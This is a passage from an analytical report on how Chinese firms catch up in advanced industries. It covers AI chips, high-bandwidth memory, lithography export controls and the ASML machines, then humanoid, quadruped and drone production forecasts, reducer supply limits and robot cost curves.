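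Equipment was more or less available in all these industries, so they show that having it is not enough to win. We can't tell from them how much a lack of equipment would hurt, which matters for advanced AI chips, where it is unavailable. A standard product probably helped solar, but ships and electric cars did well without one.

Slow acceptance by buyers looks more important. Both industries whose customers insist on long testing or foreign certification were slow. Batteries are a partial exception. Carmakers also test cells carefully, but the whitelist gave Chinese carmakers a strong reason to accept domestic ones.

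The best evidence that technical change helps late entrants comes from comparing petrol and electric cars. BYD and Geely sold petrol cars first, in the same country and to much the same buyers, but did far better once the battery replaced the engine as the hardest part. Late entrants have also won without such a change, in solar panels and ships.

Ships and combustion cars have the same ratings on the five traits but opposite results, so the traits must leave something out. The missing factor is most likely whether a late entrant can get the hardest component from someone else. Shipyards could license engines and electric-car makers could buy Chinese cells, but the makers of good petrol engines kept their know-how to themselves. This explanation fits all the cars and ships, but it came from looking at the results, so it is much less convincing than a prediction would be.

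Seven cases are very few for testing even five traits, which can combine in 32 ways if each is either present or absent. The cases are also not independent, because all seven come from one country and success in electric cars depended on success in batteries. The median time to first place is 6 years for solar, batteries and electric cars alone, and 8 years for all seven industries. Adding one more industry that was still behind after 18 years would raise the overall median to at least 13 years.

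## AI chips and memory

Chinese firms have designed capable AI processors since at least 2019, but they cannot buy the machines that make the best ones. That year Huawei launched a large AI processor called the Ascend 910, which TSMC made in Taiwan. In September 2020 American rules stopped TSMC from making chips for Huawei. Huawei kept its designs and engineers but had to find another factory, and its suppliers still can't make as many processors as it could sell.

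### What a finished design still needs

A chip design is a set of files that describe where billions of transistors and wires go. A foundry prints this design on a silicon wafer, layer by layer, with lithography machines that project patterns of light. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines. Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres, and the best of them, immersion machines, can print lines about 40 nanometres wide in one exposure. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres and print much finer lines. A foundry without EUV can still make 7-nanometre-class chips by splitting each fine layer over several DUV exposures. This takes more machine time, and the exposures must line up to within a few nanometres.

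Each extra step is another chance to ruin the chip. Industry insiders put the yield from this method at about 40%, compared with the usual 80%, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. Large chips are affected most. In the simplest model, yield is e^(−A × D), where A is the chip's area and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. The table applies this model to two production lines, assuming that the 40% and 80% refer to a chip of 800 square millimetres, about the largest that a lithography machine can print at once.

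| Chip area | Yield on the weaker line | Yield on the stronger line |
|---|---|---|
| 100 mm² (a phone chip) | 89% | 97% |
| 400 mm² | 63% | 89% |
| 800 mm² (a large AI processor) | 40% | 80% |

The weaker line has four times as many defects, which is a minor problem for phone chips but a serious one for data-centre chips. Designers reduce the effect of defects by including spare circuits and switching off faulty ones.

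The processor also needs fast memory, because reading from memory often limits how fast a chip runs a large language model more than arithmetic does. An HBM stack is made of DRAM chips, the ordinary working memory of computers, but has thousands of connections to the processor. Huawei's Ascend 950PR reads 1.6 terabytes a second from its memory and Nvidia's B300 reads 8, according to *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site.

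Stacking memory chips turns small differences in error rates into large differences in yield. CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, gets a yield of 20–30% on HBM3E, a recent generation of high-bandwidth memory, compared with around 70% at the market leader, SK Hynix of Korea, according to two unnamed people cited in The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. If these figures refer to finished stacks of eight chips, and one bad layer ruins a stack, SK Hynix gets each layer right about 96% of the time and CXMT about 84%. CXMT would then have to start nearly three times as many stacks as SK Hynix for each one it can sell.

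Next, a packaging plant mounts the processor and its memory stacks on a base with very fine wiring. A mistake here can waste a good processor and several good stacks. Packaging needs much less precise lithography than chipmaking does, so export controls hinder it less. Packaging can also compensate for weaker chips by joining several into one processor.

Finally, customers need software that runs on the chip. Programmers have written for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, since 2007. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, now has more than four million developers but is still far smaller, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Before the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, Huawei's engineers reportedly worked with it to make V4 run well on Ascend chips. But training a model is harder than running a finished one. DeepSeek and its Chinese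 competitors still train their models largely on Nvidia chips, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*.

Huawei can do the design and most of the software itself, but it depends on a foundry, memory makers and packaging plants for the rest. Its output of finished processors is limited by whichever of them can supply the least, and a solar firm with a turnkey production line had no comparable problem.

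### Where Chinese producers stood in late 2026

SMIC and CXMT publish quarterly accounts, but the most quoted numbers for Huawei's AI chips and nearly all the figures for advanced production come from press reports.

SMIC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $3.19 billion, a third more than a year earlier, according to The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m*. SMIC used 97.3% of its capacity, and Chinese customers provided 90.8% of its revenue. These figures cover everything SMIC makes, most of it on mature nodes, and its accounts don't show how many 7-nanometre-class chips it produces.

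CXMT reported revenue of 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion) for the same quarter, over seven times as much as a year earlier, and a net profit of 54.4 billion yuan, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026). *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) puts its gross margin at nearly 85%. SK Hynix had an operating margin of almost 80%, so CXMT's profit mostly reflects a worldwide memory shortage rather than unusually low costs. Downing puts CXMT's share of world DRAM revenue at 9.5%, while the research firm Counterpoint puts it at 10% in the second quarter and 9% in the third.

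Downing reports that no Chinese company yet makes high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume. Counterpoint put second-quarter market shares at 50% for SK Hynix, 33% for Samsung and 18% for America's Micron. CXMT planned to begin limited production of HBM3E by the end of 2026. One unnamed source said that CXMT's chip performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation in tests and would cost more than foreign HBM3E.

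Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects about $12 billion of AI-chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, and aims to make roughly 750,000 Ascend 950PR processors. The revenue figure is based on orders already received, so it depends on whether Huawei can deliver. SMIC makes the 950PR without EUV, on a 7-nanometre-class process called N+3. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend takes about eight months to make from the start of the wafer, compared with around three months for similar chips at TSMC.

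The reported figures suggest that memory is scarcer than wafers. A standard wafer fits about 65 chips of 800 square millimetres, and 26 of them work at a yield of 40%. At that rate, 750,000 processors would take about 2,400 wafers a month, or twice that if each processor contains two such chips. SMIC reportedly wants to raise its 7- and 5-nanometre output fivefold in two years to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies it started at about 20,000. Phone chips and other companies' AI processors use many of these wafers, but Huawei's target still looks feasible.

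The source of the memory for those processors is less clear. Each 950PR has 128 gigabytes, so 750,000 of them need 96 million gigabytes of memory designed by Huawei itself. Huawei has given few details of how this memory is made. Tom's Hardware names CXMT as Huawei's partner, but CXMT is not producing HBM in volume. The 950PR's memory is much slower than HBM3E and may be easier to make, or Huawei may be using chips bought earlier. If neither is true, Huawei is likely to miss the target.

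In September 2026 Huawei's rotating chairman, Wang Tao, said that the company's next processor, the Ascend 960DT, would go on sale in the first quarter of 2027 instead of late that year. Huawei's published plan lists the Ascend 960 with 288 gigabytes of memory and a memory bandwidth of 9.6 terabytes a second, which is higher than that of Nvidia's B300. The launch date and specifications do not show how many chips Huawei can make, and The Straits Times reported that Wang did not explain how the company would increase production.

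### Comparing computing power

Nvidia reported $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue for the quarter to October 2026, up from about $89 billion in the quarter to July. At that rate, it takes ten days to match Huawei's $12 billion.

Revenue is a poor measure of computing power because it depends on price. Huawei's quoted prices for the Ascend 950DT, a version with faster memory, rose by 20 to 50% in two months, to over 250,000 yuan ($37,000), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). That increases revenue without adding computing power. Nvidia's gross margin is 74.8%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, so it could halve its prices and still make money on the same chips. Its data-centre revenue also includes networking equipment.

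Counting chips is not much better. Nvidia shipped 2.2 million AI processors to China in 2025 and Huawei 812,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. That count weights Nvidia's fastest chip the same as the H20, which Nvidia weakened to comply with American rules.

Huawei's target can be roughly compared with Nvidia's sales in terms of computing power. Huawei's specification for the 950PR is one petaflop, or a million billion calculations a second, in FP8, a compact number format common in AI. Its target of 750,000 chips therefore comes to 750,000 petaflops. If Nvidia earns $50,000 per processor, including networking, and each delivers 4.5 petaflops, about the speed of its Blackwell chips, its quarterly sales of $107.6 billion would represent 2.15 million processors with 9.7 million petaflops. Huawei's target for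 the whole year would be about 8% of the computing power Nvidia sells in a quarter, or 2% of what it sells in a year.

This estimate could be wrong by a factor of two or more. Tom's Hardware rates the 950PR between Nvidia's H100 and H200, roughly twice as fast as Huawei's specification implies, which would raise the 2% to 4%. Other Chinese companies together shipped about as many AI processors as Huawei did in 2025, so the national total may be twice Huawei's. But Nvidia's newest Rubin chips are much faster than Blackwell, which would lower the estimate. Even under the assumptions most favorable to China, its output is less than a tenth of Nvidia's.

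Huawei makes up for weak processors by linking many of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 and delivers about 300 petaflops in a more precise number format, compared with about 180 for Nvidia's comparable system. But it uses nearly four times as much electricity, so it needs more than twice as much for the same work. China can probably supply this electricity. The market-intelligence firm ICIS expects it to have 400 gigawatts of spare generating capacity by 2030, according to DW's *China's chip ambitions shake up global tech industry* (2026). But linking more processors also requires more chips and memory, which are already scarce.

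### The machines that China can't buy

Chinese solar firms could start quickly because they were able to buy equipment on the open market, but the equipment for making advanced chips is not sold openly. Since 2019 the Dutch government has prevented ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, from selling them to China, and in 2023 it extended the controls to the best DUV machines. Chinese firms responded by buying as many of the machines still permitted as they could. According to Hindustan Times, their share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024, and by one estimate they now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023.

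The United States may soon restrict most of the remaining DUV sales. The bipartisan MATCH Act would give allied governments 150 days, with a possible 90-day extension, to adopt matching controls, according to Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*. After that, Washington would impose its own controls. The Dutch government wants the bill stopped. In early December 2026, Congress had not yet decided whether to attach it to the annual defence bill, which almost always passes.

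The bill's restrictions on repairs and software updates may matter more than its ban on sales. CXMT and the flash-memory maker YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), so a sales ban alone might not stop their growth until about 2029. Without ASML's maintenance, however, yields at Chinese plants would begin to fall within 12 to 18 months.

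China has begun to make its own immersion DUV machines. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reported in July that they were moving towards limited commercial use. Ahn Jin-ho, a Korean EUV specialist, is sceptical. He says China announced its own DUV machine some years ago, and he has not heard of any plant using it for mass production.

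EUV is much further away. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a prototype EUV light source with an output of more than 15 watts, according to The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*. A commercial machine needs about 500 watts. The real gap is probably larger, because the start-up seems to measure the light where it is produced, whereas ASML measures what is left after a mirror has collected it, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. The start-up has not shown the source running in public.

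Reuters reported in December 2025 that a larger state project in Shenzhen, whose team included former ASML engineers, had completed a prototype of a whole EUV machine early that year. The prototype produces EUV light but has not made a working chip. Beijing wants chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. Experts interviewed by the Korea Herald doubt that China will have a commercially viable machine within ten years.

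ASML's history gives some idea of how long this could take. Its early machines exposed wafers with up to 11 watts of EUV light in 2012, and chipmakers began mass production with EUV around 2018 and 2019. If China is now where ASML was in 2012, it would reach mass production in about 2033 at the same pace. China has the advantage of knowing which approach works, and some of its engineers have built such machines before. But ASML could use the best lasers and mirrors from Germany and light sources from America, while China has to develop its own versions of all of them.

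### Reserved demand and subsidy

Huawei has China's AI-chip market largely to itself, as CATL did with batteries under the battery whitelist. Nvidia had 66% of the market in 2024, according to the research firm Bernstein. In 2026 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said its share had fallen to zero. Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter assumes no revenue from data-centre processors in China, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27*.

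Putting Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at zero is an exaggeration, because smugglers still bring in some of its chips. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm, expected foreign suppliers to have 21% of the Chinese AI-server market in 2026, down from 34%. By August, TrendForce was forecasting a 90% share for Chinese suppliers.

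The US and Chinese governments both closed the Chinese market to Nvidia. Washington licensed the company to sell its H200 processor to China in 2026, on condition that buyers use it only inside the country, but Beijing told Chinese technology companies to use Nvidia hardware mainly abroad. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia had orders for the H200 but had not yet shipped any.

A closed market helps Huawei less now than the whitelist helped CATL. CATL could expand when it gained customers, but Huawei and its competitors can't get enough chips and memory for the customers they already have, so much of the extra demand just raises prices. The closed market still brings in money for research and gives programmers a reason to learn CANN. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT processors in one data centre.

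The shortage also keeps Chinese AI processors out of other markets. Eric Xu, another of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said the company has no plans for large exports because it can't meet demand at home, according to *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*, a Vietnamese news report. Chinese solar makers, by contrast, exported almost everything from the start.

DW reports that Beijing has put hundreds of billions of dollars into chipmaking. Government funding helped CXMT enter the industry. The company started in 2016 in Hefei, the city that later bought into the electric-car maker NIO. SMIC shares the cost of its factories with other investors, many of them state funds, through jointly owned subsidiaries. Those investors were due about 34% of SMIC's profit in the third quarter, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026).

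CXMT needs such help less than it used to. It raised 66.6 billion yuan, about $10 billion, by listing its shares in Shanghai in July 2026, and its profit for the same quarter was about four-fifths of that amount. Its main constraint is now equipment rather than money, according to Citrini research cited in Maruccia's *Chinese memory maker CXMT's output has grown from 40,000 to 720,000 wafers*.

### Capacity and experience

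The title of Maruccia's article overstates CXMT's growth by comparing a monthly figure with a quarterly one. CXMT could process 40,000 wafers a month in 2020 and was processing 240,000 a month by the end of 2025. That is still sixfold growth in about five years, with a doubling time of just under two years, similar to that of Chinese car batteries after 2017. China can therefore expand memory production quickly too, as long as it can get the machines.

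Forecasts for CXMT depend on how many more chipmaking machines it can get. Citrini expects it to reach 350,000 to 375,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, about as many as Micron, and thinks 950,000 is possible by 2030. Morgan Stanley expects 500,000 by 2028, roughly 15% of the world total. Even with as many wafers as Micron, CXMT would still trail it, because CXMT makes no high-end HBM and its older processes fit less memory on each wafer.

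SMIC's advanced plants can gain more from experience than from new buildings. Raising the yield on AI processors from 40% to 80% would double the output of the same machines. But learning is slow when a chip takes eight months to finish, because engineers see the full effect of a change much later than TSMC's engineers do. DUV machines also limit what practice can achieve. David Dai of Bernstein says Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have.

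That limit threatens Huawei's plan to roughly double computing power with each new generation of its Ascend processors. If transistors stop shrinking, much of the increase has to come from putting more silicon in each processor. Doubling the silicon per processor would halve the number of processors made from the same wafers, so total computing power would hardly grow. Huawei hopes to avoid this with new ways of arranging circuits, including a technique called LogicFolding, but it hasn't yet shown how well they work in large AI processors.

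### Why there is no price war yet

Chinese AI-chip makers raised prices in 2026, and SMIC ran at almost full capacity, while polysilicon makers expected to use about 35% of their capacity. Zhao Haijun, SMIC's co-chief executive, expects chip capacity to be short in 2027 and stay short until mid or late 2028 (Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, Global Times). SMIC has an interest in telling customers that capacity will be scarce, but the rising prices support his forecast.

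If demand did collapse, prices could fall a long way before chip plants closed, as they did in solar. Depreciation and similar charges make up about 42% of SMIC's cost of sales. On its third-quarter figures, SMIC's revenue could drop by almost 60% and still cover its other production costs, not counting research and office costs.

A price war is most likely in ordinary memory. DRAM chips are fairly standard, and memory makers have driven each other out of the market before. Germany's Qimonda became insolvent in 2009 and Japan's Elpida in 2012, both after prices collapsed. Memory makers are again expanding while prices are high, as solar firms did before each of their gluts. Laila Khawaja of the research firm Gavekal thinks CXMT and YMTC can lower world prices without flooding foreign markets, much as Ebrahimi expects Chinese makers of mature chips to do.

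Nvidia would be much harder to drive out than the solar incumbents were. Q-Cells had little room to cut its prices in 2011, but Nvidia could halve its own and keep a gross margin of about 50%. It is also securing scarce supplies. Its purchase commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, mainly because of long-term contracts for memory. CXMT may benefit indirectly, since makers of ordinary computers now have trouble getting DRAM from the usual suppliers. Corsair, an American maker of memory modules, is already buying more of its chips from CXMT.

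### Do the controls hold China back or speed it up?

Supporters of the controls can point out that China lacks a machine that no one will sell it and that took ASML more than 20 years to develop. Even if the Shenzhen project produces chips in 2030, its engineers will still have to raise output and yield, and TSMC, SK Hynix and Nvidia will keep advancing in the meantime. Tim Rühlig of the European Union Institute for Security Studies told DW that China may need "a decade or so" to catch up. Low yields in both processors and memory reduce China's output of finished accelerators, which by the estimates above is a few per cent of Nvidia's, despite strong demand and enormous public spending.

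The controls may have mattered even more for memory. China was already importing HBM when the US restricted it in December 2024, and Chinese firms now pay several times the normal price through unofficial channels. CXMT is starting production at a yield that would normally be far too low, which suggests its customers have no good alternative.

The case against the controls is that they gave Chinese toolmakers customers who would previously have chosen ASML or Applied Materials. When Chinese customers had a choice, they bought foreign chips and machines, and domestic suppliers struggled to gain experience. Local toolmakers had less than a tenth of equipment sales in China in 2021, after two decades of official support, and have over a quarter in 2026, by Bernstein's estimate. The controls also took away some of the revenue that pays for the foreign toolmakers' research. ASML expects China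 to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, down from 29.1% in 2025.

Stricter rules could even transfer know-how to China. A lithography specialist who writes as Lithos Graphein argues that if ASML had to stop servicing its machines in China, the machines would probably pass to a Chinese firm, Shanghai Aishengna. That firm could hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart.

Some people making this case have a commercial interest in it. Huang, who said that American policy had "largely backfired", was trying to sell chips to China, and ASML's finance chief, who says that the MATCH Act would speed up Chinese development, is trying to keep selling machines there. The rise in local toolmakers' share is better evidence than either man's opinion. But much of that rise is probably in etching, cleaning and other steps where Chinese firms were already improving, and a quarter share of equipment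 sales doesn't show how close they are to building an EUV machine.

Controls on chips also have different effects from controls on the machines that make them. Washington's limits on Nvidia's sales gave Huawei customers, but the Dutch withheld EUV machines, which limited how many of those customers Huawei could supply. From 2022 to 2024, China had a partly closed market for AI chips and could still buy hundreds of DUV machines, a combination similar to the one that helped its battery makers. Letting Nvidia back in might weaken Huawei, but Beijing would have to allow it, and its treatment of the H200 suggests it would not.

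The evidence that export controls slow China down is stronger for the next few years, because missing machines and low yields are limiting output now. It is plausible that controls speed up Chinese toolmakers over a longer period, but nobody can observe how fast they would have grown otherwise, and Beijing wanted self-sufficiency in chips well before the strictest controls. A ban on servicing ASML's machines would be a clearer test, because Chinese engineers would have 12 to 18 months to learn to maintain them before yields began to fall.

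## Robots and drones

Robot and drone makers need no equipment as hard to get as the lithography machines that limit Chinese chipmakers. A humanoid, a robot shaped roughly like a person, consists of electric motors, gears, sensors, a battery and a computer on a metal frame, and workers assemble it much like a very small electric car. Many of the parts come from industries that China already leads. Consumer drones created a market for small, powerful motors that also suit robot arms and fingers, and the growth of electric cars led to better batteries, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming—sooner than you think*.

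The gears in a robot's joints are its hardest parts to make. They must be accurate to within micrometres, whereas chips require nanometre accuracy, and Denain and Rivière point out that gear makers don't need clean rooms. Most of the machine tools that cut and grind the gears are available on the open market. China still imports many of the best ones, but it can choose between suppliers in several countries.

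A robot factory can start quickly too. Lingyi iTech, a Chinese parts supplier, began production at a robot plant in Beijing in May 2026, four months after planning began, according to a Reuters investigation in Khaleej Times, *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026). Tesla needed eight to ten months in Shanghai after breaking ground, so Lingyi probably fitted out an existing building. Lingyi plans to make 10,000 robots a year at first and 500,000 by 2030.

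Bank of America estimates that Chinese firms shipped 95% of the world's humanoids in 2025, and they already led the world in drones. An American or European company that wanted to mass-produce either would now be a late entrant.

### Robot dogs

Four-legged robots are the closest parallel in robotics to what happened with solar panels. The American company Boston Dynamics began general sales of its Spot robot in 2020, at about $75,000. Unitree, a Chinese firm founded in 2016, now has about 40% of the world market. Denain and Rivière report that Chinese makers have cut prices by over 90% relative to Boston Dynamics, and that the cheapest four-legged robots cost about $1,600. Part of that gap reflects a difference in product, since Spot is bigger and tougher than a $1,600 robot.

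World output of quadruped robots has grown from a few thousand a year to about 81,000 in 2025, and many buyers use them for inspection, security and surveillance. As in solar, the basic research was public, the parts were on sale, and the newcomer won on price. But the market is still tiny. Even at an average price of $10,000, the robots made in 2025 would bring in less than $1 billion, so Boston Dynamics has lost much less than Q-Cells or Panasonic did.

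### How fast output could grow

Denain and Rivière, researchers at the institute Epoch AI, asked in April 2026 how many robots the world could make if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They first estimated current output and its recent trend.

| Type | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds | About 81,000 | 10 months |
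| Robotic arms | About 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Wheeled robots (mostly vacuum cleaners) | About 33 million | About 3.5 years |
| Drones | About 16 million | About 2.7 years |

If these trends continued, the world would have about 75 million humanoids by 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust that number, because fast growth is easy when starting from a few hundred units and most buyers so far want humanoids for research or marketing. They consider the quadruped trend more reliable.

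They then looked at what happened to other complex goods when demand suddenly jumped. In the table, a growth factor of 1.25 means output rose 25% a year, and the last column divides the later factor by the earlier one.

| Case | Growth factor before | Growth factor after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
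| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| First-person-view drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière take an acceleration factor of 1.4 to 2.2 from the cases they consider most comparable. This would cut the doubling time to 5–8 months for quadrupeds and to 10–16 months for arms, drones and wheeled robots.

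In Denain and Rivière's main scenario, demand jumps at the end of 2027, when the world is making about 200,000 humanoids a year and output is doubling every nine months, or growing 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying that growth factor by 1.4 gives 3.5-fold growth a year, which would bring output to about 9 million a year after three years. Multiplying it by 2.2 instead would bring output to 34 million a year over the same period. They round these figures to 10–30 million humanoids, and the same method gives 15–60 million quadrupeds.

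The range leaves out the two most extreme cases. Synthetic rubber started from almost nothing, so its high growth factor is a poor guide to growth in an industry that already exists. Leaving out the drones is harder to justify, because they are the only robots in the table. An acceleration of 1.2 would give about 5 million humanoids. However, makers of these small drones, which a pilot flies through a video link, went from working in workshops to producing more than 2 million a year, which is hard to reconcile with growth of only 32% a year. That growth figure may include other kinds of drone.

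Wartime governments could also order car factories to make tanks, but no government is likely to order them to make robots in peacetime. However, a robot that could replace a worker cheaply might attract more private money than any of these wars did.

#### The parts count

Denain and Rivière calculated how many humanoid robots the world's current output of each part could equip. They found no shortage of cameras, batteries, bearings or wiring, but torque sensors, precise position sensors and certain screws would run short at somewhat more than a million humanoids a year, and servo motors at about 4.5 million.

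Precision reducers would run out first. An electric motor spins fast but with little force. A reducer is a set of gears that trades speed for force, so a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers. The numbers per humanoid below are for a fairly simple model, and the number for strain wave gears is output divided by the ceiling.

| Type of reducer | World output per year | Number per humanoid | Humanoids per year |
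|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | About 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal, or RV | About 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave, or harmonic | About 12 million | About 12 | 1 million |

The ceiling of 500,000 humanoids is about 30 times the number made in 2025, and equal to what Lingyi alone hopes to make in 2030. It assumes that every reducer in the world goes into a humanoid, but robotic arms need them too. If half of the 570,000 arms made each year have three RV reducers each, the remaining reducers are enough for only about 290,000 humanoids. More dexterous robots would lower the ceiling further. Tesla's Optimus has about 50 motors and similar moving parts in each hand, and if the whole industry copied it, the need for reducers could triple.

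Denain and Rivière expect reducer makers to double their output by 2028 and quadruple it by 2030 even without a jump in demand. If demand does jump, they think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible. Building new factories would take much of 2028, leaving about two years of full-speed growth. From this, they estimate the following yearly rates for the end of 2030.

| Type | Clearly achievable | Possible if expansion goes well | Near the limit |
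|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

Drone makers could increase output fastest because they don't need purpose-built factories. Ukraine entered late but reached very high output within a few years, though many of the motors and other parts in its drones came from China. Propellers, and possibly chips, would eventually limit production.

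These forecasts assume unlimited money and demand, factories run by ordinary people, and robots that don't yet help build more robots.

The estimate of factory space is probably the weakest part of the calculation. It is based on RoboFab, a factory where the American company Agility makes 150 to 500 humanoids a year and aims to make 10,000. Denain and Rivière assume it will reach 6,000, at least 12 times its present output. At that output per square metre, making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas and 40,000 to 120,000 workers. But RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, and scaling up its staff in proportion gives almost 800,000. Bigger plants need fewer workers per robot, so the number needed should be somewhere between these estimates. Even 800,000 is fewer people than BYD employed at the end of 2024, so finding enough workers would hardly stop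 China, though it might slow a smaller country.

### Chinese reducer makers against the Japanese

Japanese companies led in precision reducers for decades, but Chinese firms are catching up, much faster in one kind than in another. In strain wave gears, Japan's Harmonic Drive Systems still has about 28% of the world market, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Réducteurs à entraînement harmonique*. China's Leaderdrive is second with about 15%, according to Gasgoo's *Leaderdrive Plans Hong Kong IPO*, though another count ranks Japan's Nidec-Shimpo second.

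Chinese makers of harmonic reducers are competing as their solar and battery counterparts did, by adding capacity and cutting prices. Laifual, the second-largest in China, raised its capacity from 13,400 reducers a month in January 2023 to 39,600 in December 2025, according to a company announcement in JCN Newswire's *来福谐波招股进行中* (2026). That is a doubling time of about 22 months, the same as for Chinese car batteries after 2017. Laifual had 21.4% of Chinese shipments of reducers for robots in 2025 but 12.9% of the revenue, according to Gasgoo's *Laifual Drive Launches IPO, Plans to List on June 30*. Leaderdrive had roughly 27.5% of both, so Laifual's revenue per reducer was about 40% lower. Brokers cited in CFi.CN's *人形机器人爆发 谐波减速器国产替代加速* (2026) describe Japanese makers as cautious about expanding, while Leaderdrive is building capacity for another million reducers a year.

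The forecasts are much higher than those plans. *China updates standards for key robot component amid rising demand* (Global Times, 2026) cites a consultancy's estimate that shipments of the component for robots in China will rise from 1.4 million in 2025 to 20.7 million in 2030. At 12 per humanoid, the increase would be enough for about 1.6 million more humanoids a year.

World output of strain wave gears is uncertain. Leaderdrive's share of the Chinese robot market comes to 385,000 reducers. If that was most of its output and 15% of the world total, the world made about 2.6 million reducers in 2025 rather than 12 million. That would be enough for only about 215,000 humanoids a year, making strain wave gears the scarcest part. The lower figure is probably wrong, because Harmonic Drive's reported capacity of 3.47 million a year fits the higher one much better. But the estimates are too rough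 to set precise limits on how many humanoids could be built.

Chinese firms have a harder time with RV reducers than with strain wave gears. *The Technical Gap in Chinese Robot Reducers*, an engineer's blog post by zanerobotics with few sources, puts the share of Japan's Nabtesco at over 53% of the world market and 60% of China's. A strain wave gear has three main parts, and its teeth can be off by a hundredth of a millimetre. An RV reducer has 20 to 30 precision parts with tolerances at least ten times tighter. Robot makers also want two or three years of field tests before they trust a new supplier.

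That resembles the pattern in other industries, where Chinese firms were slow to catch up when many parts had to work together and buyers demanded long testing. It also means that one of the two parts with the lowest ceiling comes mainly from Japan. Still, robot makers depend less on Nabtesco than chipmakers do on ASML, because Chinese firms already sell RV reducers for less demanding uses and humanoid designers can often choose another kind of gear.

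### What a thousandfold increase would do to costs

Humanoid robots would find few buyers if they cost as much as luxury cars, however many the factories could make. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd starts from a price of $100,000 at an output of about 10,000 a year. He assumes that the cost falls by 20% each time production doubles, as it did in solar. Making 1,000 times as many robots takes about ten doublings, which would cut the price to 10.7% of its starting level, or about $10,700. Todd rounds this to $10,000.

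The result depends heavily on the 20% learning rate. Todd gives a range of 5 to 40% for other industries, and the price would be $60,000 at the low end and $600 at the high end. At the 9.2% that Barwick and colleagues found for learning by doing in batteries, it would be about $38,000, although cheaper parts and better designs would lower it further. Todd also uses yearly output, while Wright's law uses cumulative output. The two rise in proportion only if production grows at a steady rate.

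Todd then reasons that a humanoid contains about a tenth of the material in a car, so its cost might eventually fall to $1,000, or $2,000 if the fine mechanics stay expensive. This step is more speculative. If costs fall 20% with each doubling of production, a second tenfold fall would require production to rise another thousandfold, to 10 billion robots a year.

Actual prices are already well below his starting point. The average price of Unitree's humanoids fell 72%, from 593,400 yuan in 2023 to 166,400 yuan (about $23,000) in 2025. World output doubled about four times in those two years, so the price fell by about 27% per doubling. Some of the drop probably reflects a shift to smaller robots. Morgan Stanley expects half-size models such as Unitree's G1 to make up about 70% of shipments in 2026, according to The Business Times' *‘How many will survive?’*.

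A $10,000 robot that works day and night for three years costs about 40 cents an hour. Maintenance doubles that, electricity adds 3 cents, and Todd expects the cost of running the AI to fall from perhaps $10 an hour to almost nothing within six years. His total of under $1 an hour is correct on those assumptions. But robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, according to a review by Epoch AI. A robot five times slower would cost a little over $4 for each hour of human work it replaced, which is cheap by American standards but saves much less in countries with low wages.

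Todd also suggests that converted car factories could make a billion robots a year, perhaps within five years. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, weighing about 1,500 kg each. If half that weight went into 80 kg robots, the factories could make about 840 million. Denain and Rivière estimate that a factory can make about as many humanoids per square metre as cars, which would put the output of all the world's car plants at around 80 million. Floor space is probably a better guide than weight, since fitting dozens of small joints takes time and room however light they are. Making a billion humanoids a year would also require 6 billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times current output.

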